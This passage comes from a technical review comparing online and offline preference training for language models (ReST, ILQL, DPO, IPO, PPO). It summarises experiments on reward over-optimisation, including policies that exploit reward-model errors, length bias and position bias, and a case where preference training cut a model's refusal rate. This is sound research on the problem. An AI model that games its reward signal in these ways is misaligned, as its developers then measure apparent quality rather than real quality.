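for every answer that passes, and zero for the others. No answer becomes more than 1/p times as likely as before, and the KL divergence is exactly log(1/p). In the example, C and D both score above 1 and together make up 20% of the reference policy's answers. Even with unlimited samples, D therefore rises only from 1% to 5%. The mean gold reward is 1.75, at a cost of 1.6 nats.

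A stricter filter weakens this protection. If the team keeps only answers that score above 2, just D is left, and the gold reward is −3. A very large sample with a very high threshold can thus find the reward model's errors much as an online run does. Fine-tuning on the winners of best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, at most 3.6 nats for n = 100. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 this way.

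These limits hold if the policy reproduces the filtered answers in their exact proportions. A real network generalises, so it might write an answer longer than any in the data. But the imitation loss is lowest when the policy matches the data, so training does not push the network towards even longer answers.

Weighted learning has the same cap on its score, but below that cap it protects much less against overfitting. Suppose the 60 stored answers are 30 copies of A, 18 of B, 11 of C and one of D. With weights of exp(r/β) and β = 0.5, the single D carries 97% of the total weight. With the filter that keeps everything above 1, D would be only one of the twelve examples kept, or 8%. Exponential weights can therefore train the policy to give one overrated answer almost every time, even without fresh sampling.

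### ReST and its comparison with online training

ReST, the translation method of Gulcehre and colleagues, builds on filtered imitation and alternates between Grow and Improve steps. In a Grow step, the current policy translates each source sentence many times. The reward model scores these translations, which join the original human ones in a single dataset. An Improve step is one round of filtered imitation on this dataset. Several Improve steps follow each Grow step, with rising thresholds such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each Improve step starts from the previous policy and uses a lower learning rate, because the filtered sets shrink and language models quickly overfit small datasets.

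Sampling takes a lot of compute, so ReST uses each batch of samples several times. With one Grow step, ReST is an offline method. A second Grow step draws new samples from the improved policy, which raises the limit set by the first dataset and makes the method semi-online.

The comparison with online training used German-to-English translation and a small transformer. The reward model was Metric X, which scores a translation without seeing a human reference. These are the mean rewards on a scale from 0 to 100:

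| Method | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Supervised model | 70.9 |
| ReST, one Grow step, no Improve steps | 71.9 |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| Online PPO | 71.6 |

PPO used 24 million distinct samples, compared with 16 million for ReST with one Grow step and 32 million with two. The PPO policy's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a human translation, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues interpret this drop as a possible sign of reward hacking.

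This is weak evidence that offline training resists overfitting. PPO raised the reward by only 0.7 points, and a policy that was exploiting the reward model should have gained much more. A badly tuned or unstable run would explain both the small gain and the loss of BLEU. The result also contradicts the other half of the common view, that online training reaches higher scores, because the offline method reached the higher proxy score. One PPO result is too little evidence for broad conclusions about online training.

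The human ratings don't settle the question either, because raters compared ReST only with the supervised model. On a scale of 0 to 6, they rated every ReST variant above the supervised baseline, but they ranked the variants differently from the reward model. Plain imitation got the highest rewards, while a variant with a value function and a KL penalty did well with human raters. The reward kept rising with more Grow steps, but human scores were highest after one.

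Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the original data. They had noticed that it sometimes gave a translation a higher score when they repeated the sentence. They warn that each Grow step increases the risk of overfitting the reward model, as expected if much of the protection comes from keeping the samples fixed.

Later versions of ReST changed the filter. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) applied a simplified ReST to mathematics and programming and replaced the learned reward with a score for whether each answer is correct, which leaves the policy much less to exploit. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses reward-based filtering only to select partial answers. The policy then generates new continuations and learns from them online, so the best stored answer no longer limits its score.

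### How ILQL handles unfamiliar tokens

Filtering accepts or rejects whole answers, so it cannot combine a good opening from one with a good ending from another, as Q-learning can in principle. Q-learning estimates Q(h, a), the total future reward expected after adding token a to the text h. In the standard version, the value of a text is the highest Q among all possible next tokens. A fixed dataset contains only a few of these tokens, so the network's estimates for the rest are guesses. Taking the maximum then favours whichever token the network has overestimated most. Gulcehre and colleagues tried Q-learning for translation, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and it did worse than supervised learning.

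ILQL, the method introduced by Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, avoids this maximum by fitting the value V(h) only to the Q-values of tokens that occur in the data. Tokens that never occur have no influence on this fit. The squared error has weight τ when Q is above V and 1 − τ when it is below. If two tokens are equally common after h and have Q-values of 0 and 1, the fitted V is 0.5 at τ = 0.5 and 0.9 at τ = 0.9. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest Q among the tokens that follow h in the data.

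To generate text, ILQL starts from a model that imitates the dataset and shifts its token probabilities:

π(a|h) ∝ π_data(a|h) · exp(k · (Q(h, a) − V(h)))

where k sets the strength of the shift. The imitation model still gives a little probability to tokens that the data never contain, and their Q-values could be badly wrong. An extra loss therefore pushes those Q-values down relative to the Q-values of the tokens in the data. This is a form of pessimism, applied one token at a time.

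Snell and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on four million Reddit comments, using a reward of 0 for harmless comments, −5 for moderately toxic ones and −10 for toxic ones. ILQL averaged 0.0, compared with −0.74 for imitating only the non-toxic comments and −3.51 for imitating all of them. When ILQL was trained on a reward for upvotes instead, it averaged −5.00 on the toxicity scale, worse than ordinary imitation. Caution about unseen tokens does not help when the reward leaves out something important, in this case toxicity.

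The safeguard can also fail on long answers, because every next token can be familiar while the whole answer is unlike any in the data. A reward model may then misjudge the answer. ILQL took roughly twice as long to train as supervised methods, and its experiments did not track gold reward as optimisation increased.

### Why preference pairs do not hold the policy in place

DPO has neither a filter nor an explicit penalty on unseen tokens. Suppose that the four-answer dataset contains pairs drawn from A, B and C, so that the loss depends only on the ratios between their probabilities. Now halve the probabilities of A, B and C and give everything they lose to D:

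| Policy | A | B | C | D | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 30% | 19% | 1% | 0.65 |
| After the shift | 25% | 15% | 9.5% | 50.5% | −1.18 |

The ratios between A, B and C are the same as before, so the DPO loss is unchanged at every value of β, and so is the IPO loss. Yet the policy has moved 1.6 nats and now outputs D half the time, which can happen without any reward model overrating D.

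The original objective would have penalized those 1.6 nats. The DPO loss reflects the KL penalty only through the answers in its pairs, so it has no term for D. An online run would soon sample D, and the penalty would lower its probability unless the reward model gave it a high score.

The calculation shows that the loss permits this shift, but not that training will cause it. If each answer had an independent logit (the score the model turns into a probability), an update on one pair would raise the winner's logit, lower the loser's and leave D's unchanged. Language models use the same parameters for all answers, so an update on one pair can also change the logits of other answers.

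### When preferred answers become less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, study what they call likelihood displacement, in which the loss falls but the preferred answers become less likely. They used DPO to train three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a single prompt with one-token answers. The preferred token's probability dropped by at least 0.21 in every run. The drop was sometimes harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but close variants such as "yes" gained. But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained.

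Their explanation involves the model's last layer, which stores a vector for each token. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with another vector that summarises the text so far. An update that favours "No" over "Never" pushes the summary vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose the token vectors differ only along one axis of agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at 2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is then +1, and a small step in that direction changes the logits of "Never", "No" and "Yes" in the proportions −3, −2 and +2. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. Similar answers are therefore especially prone to displacement.

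The effect can be serious. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose answers the model represented most similarly prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an imitation term to the loss.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, offer a different explanation. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find that the ratio of the two gradients is

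(gradient for rejected answer) / (gradient for preferred answer) = −π(y_w)/π(y_l)

As the rejected answer becomes rare, its gradient grows and the preferred answer's gradient fades. On this view, DPO mainly suppresses bad answers, and the preferred answers also become less likely because the two share many tokens. But the imbalance depends partly on the choice of variable, since the two gradients are equal and opposite with respect to log-probabilities, which are closer to what a network adjusts. The shared tokens and parameters are probably a more important reason that preferred answers become less likely.

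Their experiments also suggest that the source of the pairs matters. For Baichuan2-13B on mathematics problems, the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge gave full marks rose from 32.2% to 37.1% when both answers in each pair came from the model itself, but fell to 26.8% when both came from elsewhere. The 33-billion-parameter version improved with both kinds of data, reaching 47.5% with its own answers and 46.6% with answers from elsewhere.

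### Over-optimisation without a reward model

The broadest measurements come from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss is zero once the preferred answer leads by a fixed margin. For each model size and method, they tried seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the policy's summaries with the ones in the dataset, and took the policy's win rate as the gold reward.

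Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell, as in the PPO experiments of Gao and colleagues. Under weak KL constraints, most 6.9B runs did best after only a quarter of one epoch, or about 23,000 pairs, and then got worse. Overfitting from repeated training on the same pairs cannot explain this decline, because the model had not yet seen any pair twice. The evaluation used 256 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Single dips may be noise, but the same rise and fall appeared across methods and model sizes. DPO and SLiC also showed it with a different model, Gemma2-2B, and a different dataset.

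IPO usually reached a lower KL divergence at the same β and over-optimised less, as the finite target in its loss would suggest. The 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. The 1B model did badly with all three methods, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the policy's size made little difference to the peak, whereas a larger reward model raised it. A directly aligned policy is also its own implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

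The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO also fitted these win rates well. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in √KL fitted about as well as the formula. The fit confirms that win rates rise and then fall, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of training share a mechanism.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss not constraining how probability is distributed outside the dataset. In their simplest example, one judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 and another prefers the reverse. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever the two answers are equally likely, so a model can minimise it by giving each answer 50% or by giving all the probability to an unlabelled third answer. They also trained a small recurrent network on a tree of possible action sequences, using a single preference pair. All three methods moved substantial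 probability to sequences outside the training data, although the DPO results varied a lot between runs.

They also connect this problem to Q-learning. One can interpret a DPO policy's logits as Q-values divided by β. The value of a text is then β · log Σ exp(Q/β), where the sum runs over all possible next tokens, including those that never occur in the data. As β shrinks, this expression approaches the maximum Q-value, which ILQL avoids using, so a low β makes the policy depend more on optimistic estimates for unfamiliar tokens.

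Falling likelihoods are not always a sign of trouble. Teams often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers first, so those answers resemble samples from π_ref. For such samples,

E[log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x))] ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

which cannot be positive. Almost any movement away from the reference policy will therefore lower the average log-probability of the preferred answers. In the experiments, win rates improved as this average began to fall and declined only after it had fallen further.

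For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was a good predictor of the win rate, so the decline was hard to detect from training statistics. Correcting for length did not remove over-optimisation. Without some measure of gold reward, a team could miss that its policy is getting worse while its offline loss improves.

### DPO and PPO on the same tasks

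The experiments with Pythia did not include an online method. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compare DPO with PPO, which is online, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They first prove that any policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, provided that the reward model fits the same pairs as well as possible. DPO can therefore make any error that PPO can.

They also argue that DPO has bad solutions that PPO lacks. In their example, the reference policy gives 50% probability to each of two answers and 0% to a third, and the only training pair has answer 1 preferred to answer 2. The DPO loss is minimal as long as answer 2 has zero probability, even if the policy gives answer 3 a probability of 90%. This cannot be a solution for PPO, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

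This part of the argument requires a probability of exactly zero, but a language model gives every answer at least a tiny probability. Any policy π that minimises the DPO loss is then also the ideal PPO policy for its own implicit reward, which is a reward model that fits the pairs equally well. The difference in practice must come from which of these many solutions each method tends to find.

A small experiment by Xu and colleagues gives some evidence on that point. They trained small networks on 8 prompts with 8 possible answers each, using preference pairs that covered only some of the answers. In one case, DPO raised the probability of unlabelled answers from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated some unlabelled answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them, and PPO found the best policy.

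They then tested larger models. The iterative DPO in the table repeatedly samples new answers and labels them with a reward model or a program, so it is semi-online.

| Test and model | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue score, Llama 2 7B | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe answers, Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness in the safety test | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
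| CodeContests pass rate, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The dialogue score came from a reward model that was not used in training. GPT-4 also preferred PPO's dialogue answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. In the safety test, DPO's results depended heavily on its data. Only 55.4% of its answers were safe when it started from a model trained on an unrelated dataset. Further fine-tuning on safe answers raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe brought it to 95.8%.

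The programming result is the most dramatic, but it provides the least evidence about learned rewards because PPO's reward came from running test cases, so there was no reward model to overfit. DPO learned from stored correct and incorrect programs and produced many meaningless code fragments. This is consistent with probability moving to answers outside the data, but the researchers did not trace where it went.

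Xu and colleagues also put considerable work into tuning PPO. On easy problems from another programming benchmark, a basic version of PPO cut the pass rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalised advantages, larger batches and a slowly updated reference policy raised it to 44.4%. An untuned PPO could easily have lost to DPO, which may help explain PPO's poor result in the ReST comparison. PPO had a clear but moderate advantage in the dialogue test, which is the most relevant test for reward overfitting.

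### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers still find over-optimisation in DPO. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) returned to Reddit summaries and judged them with a separate gold reward model. It plotted win rates against √KL and again fitted the curve from Gao and colleagues. With weak regularisation, a version of DPO corrected with importance sampling avoided over-optimisation and stayed at a much lower KL divergence than standard DPO.

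*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same task for four epochs and compared DPO with a loss designed to limit displacement. Across ten random seeds, the new loss had a statistically significant lead from two epochs onwards, which grew with further training. That is much later than the quarter of an epoch seen with Pythia. The difference might come from the model or from LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added parameters, but β and the learning rate could matter just as much.

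*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) seeks a guarantee against over-optimisation, so researchers do not regard the problem as solved. But the models in the two 2026 papers date from 2024 and, at about 8 billion parameters, are much smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Larger Pythia models over-optimised less, so the effect may be weaker in the leading models, though three model sizes are too few to extrapolate from confidently.

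### Which offline methods deserve the word "robust"

Filtered imitation has the best claim to being called robust, at least if robustness means a small gap between proxy and gold reward. This holds only if its samples stay fixed and its threshold is not so strict that mainly answers the proxy overrates pass. Its quality should also decline slowly when training runs too long, since further training mostly brings the policy closer to the same filtered answers. Memorisation can still reduce quality, and each new round of samples weakens the protection that a fixed dataset provides. Weighted learning is robust only when its weights are mild or its dataset contains no badly overrated answers.

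ILQL is robust in a narrower way. It guards against wrong value estimates for unfamiliar tokens, but it still optimizes a bad reward on familiar ones. A fixed dataset alone does not make DPO robust. Its gold reward can fall before the end of the first epoch, and its loss may not show this decline. IPO is more robust, especially in larger models, although its loss also leaves out answers that appear in no pair.

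None of these experiments shows that offline training gives more gold reward than online training at equal KL divergence. The ReST comparison and the tests by Xu and colleagues did not match policies by KL divergence, and the Pythia study had no online runs.

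## Which does better when true quality is measured

A fair comparison of online and offline training needs a measure of true quality that neither method trains on. Both methods should also learn from the same judgements, drift equally far from the reference policy and be tuned with equal care. None of the experiments below meets all of these conditions. In most, online training does better, by margins from less than one point to about thirty. In one, offline training did better when the online runs relied on a reward model learned from the offline runs' data.

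### The same labels, loss and drift

The best-controlled comparison is *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024). It used four public datasets of preference pairs: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots.

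They first trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the human choices. A preference model reads two answers and estimates the probability that the first is better, whereas a reward model scores one answer at a time. The preference model then served as the gold model and relabelled all the pairs, as the gold model did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

The offline branch trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the existing answer pairs, as relabelled by the gold model. The online branch used the same pairs to train a proxy preference model, also with 770 million parameters. Its policy then generated two new answers to each prompt and learned from the proxy's choice between them, which could be wrong. Both branches started from the same supervised policy and minimised the IPO loss.

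The gold model scored each policy by comparing the policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong fixed opponent. The researchers had trained this opponent online against the gold model itself, an advantage that neither branch had.

With both online and offline training, the gold win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. At equal KL divergence, the online policies generally had a higher win rate, and their peak was higher on all four datasets. The differences were larger for summaries and helpfulness than for Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. If robustness means gold reward at equal KL divergence, offline training was less robust here. Because both methods used the same loss, KL divergence is also a fairer basis for comparing them than it was for comparing PPO with best-of-n.

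The tuning was unequal, but mostly in favour of offline training. All the online results used one setting, with 4,000 steps and a fixed learning rate and β. The offline results pooled runs from a sweep over three learning rates, three values of β and two run lengths, the longer one 20,000 steps. Because the pool includes poor runs, the fair comparison is with the best offline result at each KL divergence, whichever setting produced it, and the online policies still did better. However, earlier work had extensively tuned the online setting for summaries, one of the two tasks with the largest differences.

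Preference models tend to favour an answer slightly because of its position in the pair. Training the proxy on both orders did not fully remove this bias, and the online policy easily exploited what was left. Tang and colleagues therefore scored each pair in both orders with the proxy and used the difference. Without this correction, the online results might have looked much worse.

The experiment has other limits. The gold model and the proxies belong to the same T5 family, so the gold score counts any error they share as quality. The prompts came from the training data, so the results are weak evidence about new prompts. The models were small even by 2024 standards and were trained on answers of at most 128 tokens.

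### Attempts to close the gap

Tang and colleagues then changed one part of the experiment at a time to see which differences between the branches mattered.

The researchers first tested whether the gap comes from the data, since an online run produces answers from many successive policies and so may cover a wider range of answers. They saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, with training statistics that mostly matched to about 0.1%. When the new policy trained on the same pairs and labels in random order, it did little better overall than ordinary offline training. Wider coverage alone therefore cannot explain the gap. Chatbot Arena was a possible exception, because there the shuffled data brought the policy much closer to the online result.

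Mild shuffling hardly changed the relationship between win rate and KL divergence, so a policy can apparently learn well from answers that are slightly out of date. Heavier shuffling lowered the win rate.

Better answers did not help offline training either. In this test, the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, wrote both answers in every pair. An offline policy trained on these pairs for 20,000 steps improved only slightly on the supervised policy and stayed far below the online policy. The gold model labelled the pairs, so label errors cannot explain the result. Imitating the strong answers would presumably have worked much better. The failure concerns a loss that only contrasts two answers, both of which the policy being trained would rarely write.

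Two more datasets support this reading. One paired answers from the supervised policy with answers from an online policy after 800 steps. The other paired answers from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 steps. In both, the paired answers differed greatly in quality, but the dataset that included the supervised policy's answers gave clearly better results. The original pairs, which resemble the supervised policy's writing, were also hard to beat. Closeness to the starting policy mattered more than the quality of the answers or the contrast between them.

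The offline policies produced worse answers than the online policies but were better at identifying the better answer in a stored pair. When each policy's implicit reward was used to choose between the two answers, the offline policies matched the gold model's choice 60% to 70% of the time, while the online policies matched it about 50% of the time or slightly less. Poor classification therefore does not seem to explain the offline policies' worse answers. Among the offline policies, accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate, much as Rafailov and colleagues found with Pythia.

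The proxy preference model was a better classifier than any policy of its size, with 70% to 90% accuracy on its training pairs. It also classified the online run's new answers more accurately than either policy did. But its accuracy on those answers declined during the run, which partly explains why the online policies eventually over-optimised.

The researchers also replaced IPO with a non-contrastive loss, "best-of-2", which fine-tunes the policy on the winner of each pair and ignores the loser. Online training still did better, except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training did about as well, and slightly better at high KL divergence. With this loss, shuffled online data worked roughly as well as the online run. So for imitation, having the right answers in the dataset explains most of the gap, whereas for IPO their order also matters. Building such a dataset still requires doing the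 online run first.

Finally, they trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters against the same proxy. Larger policies reached higher peaks at about the same KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues also found. On two of the three tasks tested, training on shuffled online data came much closer to true online training as the policies grew. The gap for ordinary offline training shrank far more slowly and may stop shrinking. They tested only three sizes, up to 11 billion parameters, so the results don't establish what happens in the models of late 2026.

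### How fresh the answers need to be

The result with mild shuffling suggests that a policy could refresh its training answers only occasionally. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained one copy of the policy on answers generated by another, and copied the trained weights to the generating copy after every *s* updates. Training is fully online when s = 1, offline when s = ∞, and semi-online in between.

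One set of runs used real user requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. An open reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the answers, and DPO learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring answer to each prompt. The offline run used the same reward model to score answers from the starting policy. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of fresh sampling better than one between PPO with a reward model and DPO on an old human dataset. GRPO, which used the reward scores directly, was a second online method.

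The other set of runs used mathematics problems, and a program checked the final answers. Each pair for DPO consisted of a random correct answer and a random incorrect one.

The table gives the results as percentages. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are sets of open-ended requests, and a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer. The AlpacaEval figures include a statistical correction for answer length. Math500 is a set of competition math problems.

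| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | – | – | – | – | 58.9 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 | – |
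| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

(The original table appears to have two column headings in the wrong order. The arrangement here follows the form of its error margins and a second table in the same paper, which repeats some of the figures.)

Offline DPO improved on the starting model in every column, and every other method improved on offline DPO. Semi-online training came close to fully online training in most columns. With s = 10, a run of 1,500 updates refreshes the writing copy 150 times instead of 1,500, yet its AlpacaEval scores were within two points of online DPO's. Training with s = 100 was too unstable for the WildChat runs but worked as well as any other setting in mathematics.

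Two OpenAI models, rather than people, scored the open-ended answers, and the size of the effects depended on which one was used. Offline DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 26 points with GPT-4 as the judge but by only 7 with GPT-4o. Online DPO beat offline DPO by a large margin with either judge, at 30 and 23 points. The ranking of online DPO and GRPO is less certain, because GRPO had the highest score on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge.

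The WildChat comparison also disadvantaged the offline run by using only 1,000 prompts, a problem unrelated to the reward model. With batches of 32, 1,500 updates go through the prompts about 48 times. Only the online run gets new answers on each pass, so the offline run may overfit its stored answers in the ordinary sense. Storing more answers per prompt or using more prompts might have narrowed the gap. The mathematics runs drew on about 260,000 problems and showed a much smaller gap, around 5 points on Math500, although the different reward could also explain this.

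The results are limited evidence about resistance to overfitting. Lanchantin and colleagues did not match the policies by KL divergence. They picked the best checkpoint of each run by its reward-model score on held-out prompts, divided by answer length. They adjusted for length because answers grew longer during online and semi-online training as the policies exploited the reward model's preference for long answers. With this adjustment, judged quality improved a great deal despite the exploitation. The experiment does not show what would have happened if they had selected checkpoints by raw reward.

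Online DPO on WildChat alone, using a reward model that favoured answers people like in conversation, lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. AlpacaEval would not detect this loss. Training on conversation and mathematics together gave 57.3% on Math500 and an AlpacaEval score slightly above that of the WildChat run. There is no matching figure for offline DPO on WildChat, so it is unclear whether online training harms mathematical ability more than offline training does.

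### A smaller gap across eleven benchmarks

Judges such as GPT-4 mainly assess how good an answer looks. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a broader gold measure, the average score across six categories of ability from 11 benchmarks. They trained TÜLU 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets. PPO's reward model was trained on the same pairs as DPO, and its prompts came from the same dataset, so both methods had the same labels.

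PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, but the mean difference was only 0.7 points. The categories differed more:

| Category | PPO minus DPO, mean over five datasets |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

Much of this comes from single datasets. With Chatbot Arena data, PPO scored 12.1 points higher than DPO on safety, while on the other four datasets the two were less than a point apart. PPO scored lower than DPO on truthfulness on four of the five datasets, by as much as 8 points. On UltraFeedback, which gave the best results overall, PPO was ahead by 1.2 points on average and also scored higher on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. With DPO alone, the average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

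The gain in reasoning may have little to do with avoiding reward errors. PPO-trained models were much more likely to write out their steps on mathematics problems, even without examples that did so. A policy can discover this useful behavior by sampling, but a fixed set of pairs may contain too few examples of it.

Ivison and colleagues also tested longer PPO training. Scores kept improving on AlpacaEval but got worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions. The same run was therefore over-optimised by one gold measure while still improving by another. Most comparisons of online and offline training rely on a single judge model, so they can miss this kind of decline.

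Increasing the reward model's size from 13 to 70 billion parameters nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16 sampling, from 5.8 to 10.3 points. With PPO, the larger model raised the overall average by only 0.6 points, mostly because of GSM8K. Some of the reward model's extra accuracy evidently did not carry over into the trained policy.

### When the reward model is the weak link

In the experiments so far, the online policies had a reward model good enough for them to outperform policies trained offline. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, a study from NVIDIA, shows how much this advantage depends on the quality of the reward model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 340-billion-parameter reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the gold judge. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, sampled several answers from each model for each of 120,000 prompts, and had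 the gold judge score them. Each preference pair contained the highest-scoring answer and another chosen at random.

Their training loss, RPO, extends DPO so that it can use the size of a reward gap. For two answers, it computes a target probability q from the explicit rewards and a probability p from the policy's implicit rewards:

- q = σ(η · (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))
- p = σ(implicit reward of y₁ − implicit reward of y₂)

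The loss is KL(q ‖ p), with η as a scaling factor. If q = 1, it equals the DPO loss. If the two answers are almost equally good, q is close to one half, so training does not push the policy to drive them far apart. The version below extends this to four answers per prompt. The figures are win rates over the starting model, measured by the gold judge on new prompts.

| Training | Source of the reward or label | 8B | 70B |
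|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Gold judge, stored pairs | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Offline RPO | Gold judge, stored answers | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Online RPO | Gold judge, fresh answers | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online RPO | Learned reward model, fresh answers | 57.3% | 52.9% |

When the gold judge scored the fresh answers, online training beat the same loss offline by about 8 points. In practice, this corresponds to having a dependable checker. In the last row, which is closer to ordinary RLHF, a reward model trained on the preference data replaced the gold judge. Online training then barely exceeded the 50% win rate that an unchanged model would get, and it fell far behind offline DPO. The learned reward kept rising while the gold reward dropped.

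A badly chosen stopping point cannot explain the online policies' poor result. For every method, Sun and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest gold reward on validation prompts, which few teams can do. In this experiment, offline training appeared more robust, because it reached a higher gold reward from the same preference data.

This contradicts the result of Tang and colleagues, whose proxies were also trained on the same pairs as the offline policies. Several differences could be responsible. NVIDIA's offline pairs came from the policy's own starting model, the kind of data that worked best in the DeepMind ablations, and each winner was the best of several samples. NVIDIA's 8B reward model also had to imitate a model more than 40 times its size, while the DeepMind proxies imitated a gold model about 14 times their size and from the same family. The 70B online runs were short,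 at no more than 250 updates, or 13% of one pass over the prompts, and the NVIDIA researchers had the resources for only one run with the best settings. They call their reward-model training naive and do not rule out that better training would reverse the result.

Newer studies are similarly divided. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on real user conversations and used them for both offline and online DPO. Offline DPO with four sampled answers per prompt brought almost no improvement, while online DPO helped, most of all on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In *CroCo*, a study of multilingual training, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) sampled 64 answers per prompt, scored them with an external reward model and trained on selected pairs. Online preference training did not improve on this offline version. Offline DPO raised the average benchmark score of a 9-billion-parameter model in 10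 of 14 settings, though mostly by about a point.

The number of samples might explain some of the difference. Picking the best of 64 answers is much more selective than picking the best of four, with KL bounds of 3.2 and 0.6 nats respectively. An offline dataset built from best-of-64 answers already contains some of the search an online run would do. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two studies also differ in their models, tasks and reward models.

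Judge quality also matters at small scale. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with online DPO and compared two judges of about half a billion parameters. Results were substantially worse when the judge was a weak language model than when it was a dedicated reward model.

Outside language modelling, *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO on a model that predicts protein structures, giving both versions the same number of evaluations. It measured quality with the TM-score instead of a learned reward. The TM-score compares a predicted structure with the real one on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 evaluations, the two versions hardly differed. With 1,000, online DPO averaged 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every number of evaluations tested. The test covered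 one protein, with five random seeds. The result supports the view that online training makes better use of a trustworthy score, but it doesn't show what happens when the score is wrong.

### Offline training for research agents

For some tasks, generating new answers is expensive. A research agent may search the web a dozen times before it answers a question, and online training repeats those searches for every sample. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *OffSeeker* that 50 steps of GRPO on such an agent cost about $350 in search fees alone, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They trained their 8-billion-parameter agent offline. It first imitated 33,000 research sessions recorded from stronger models, then learned by DPO from 21,000 pairs of its own sessions, which a language model had graded.

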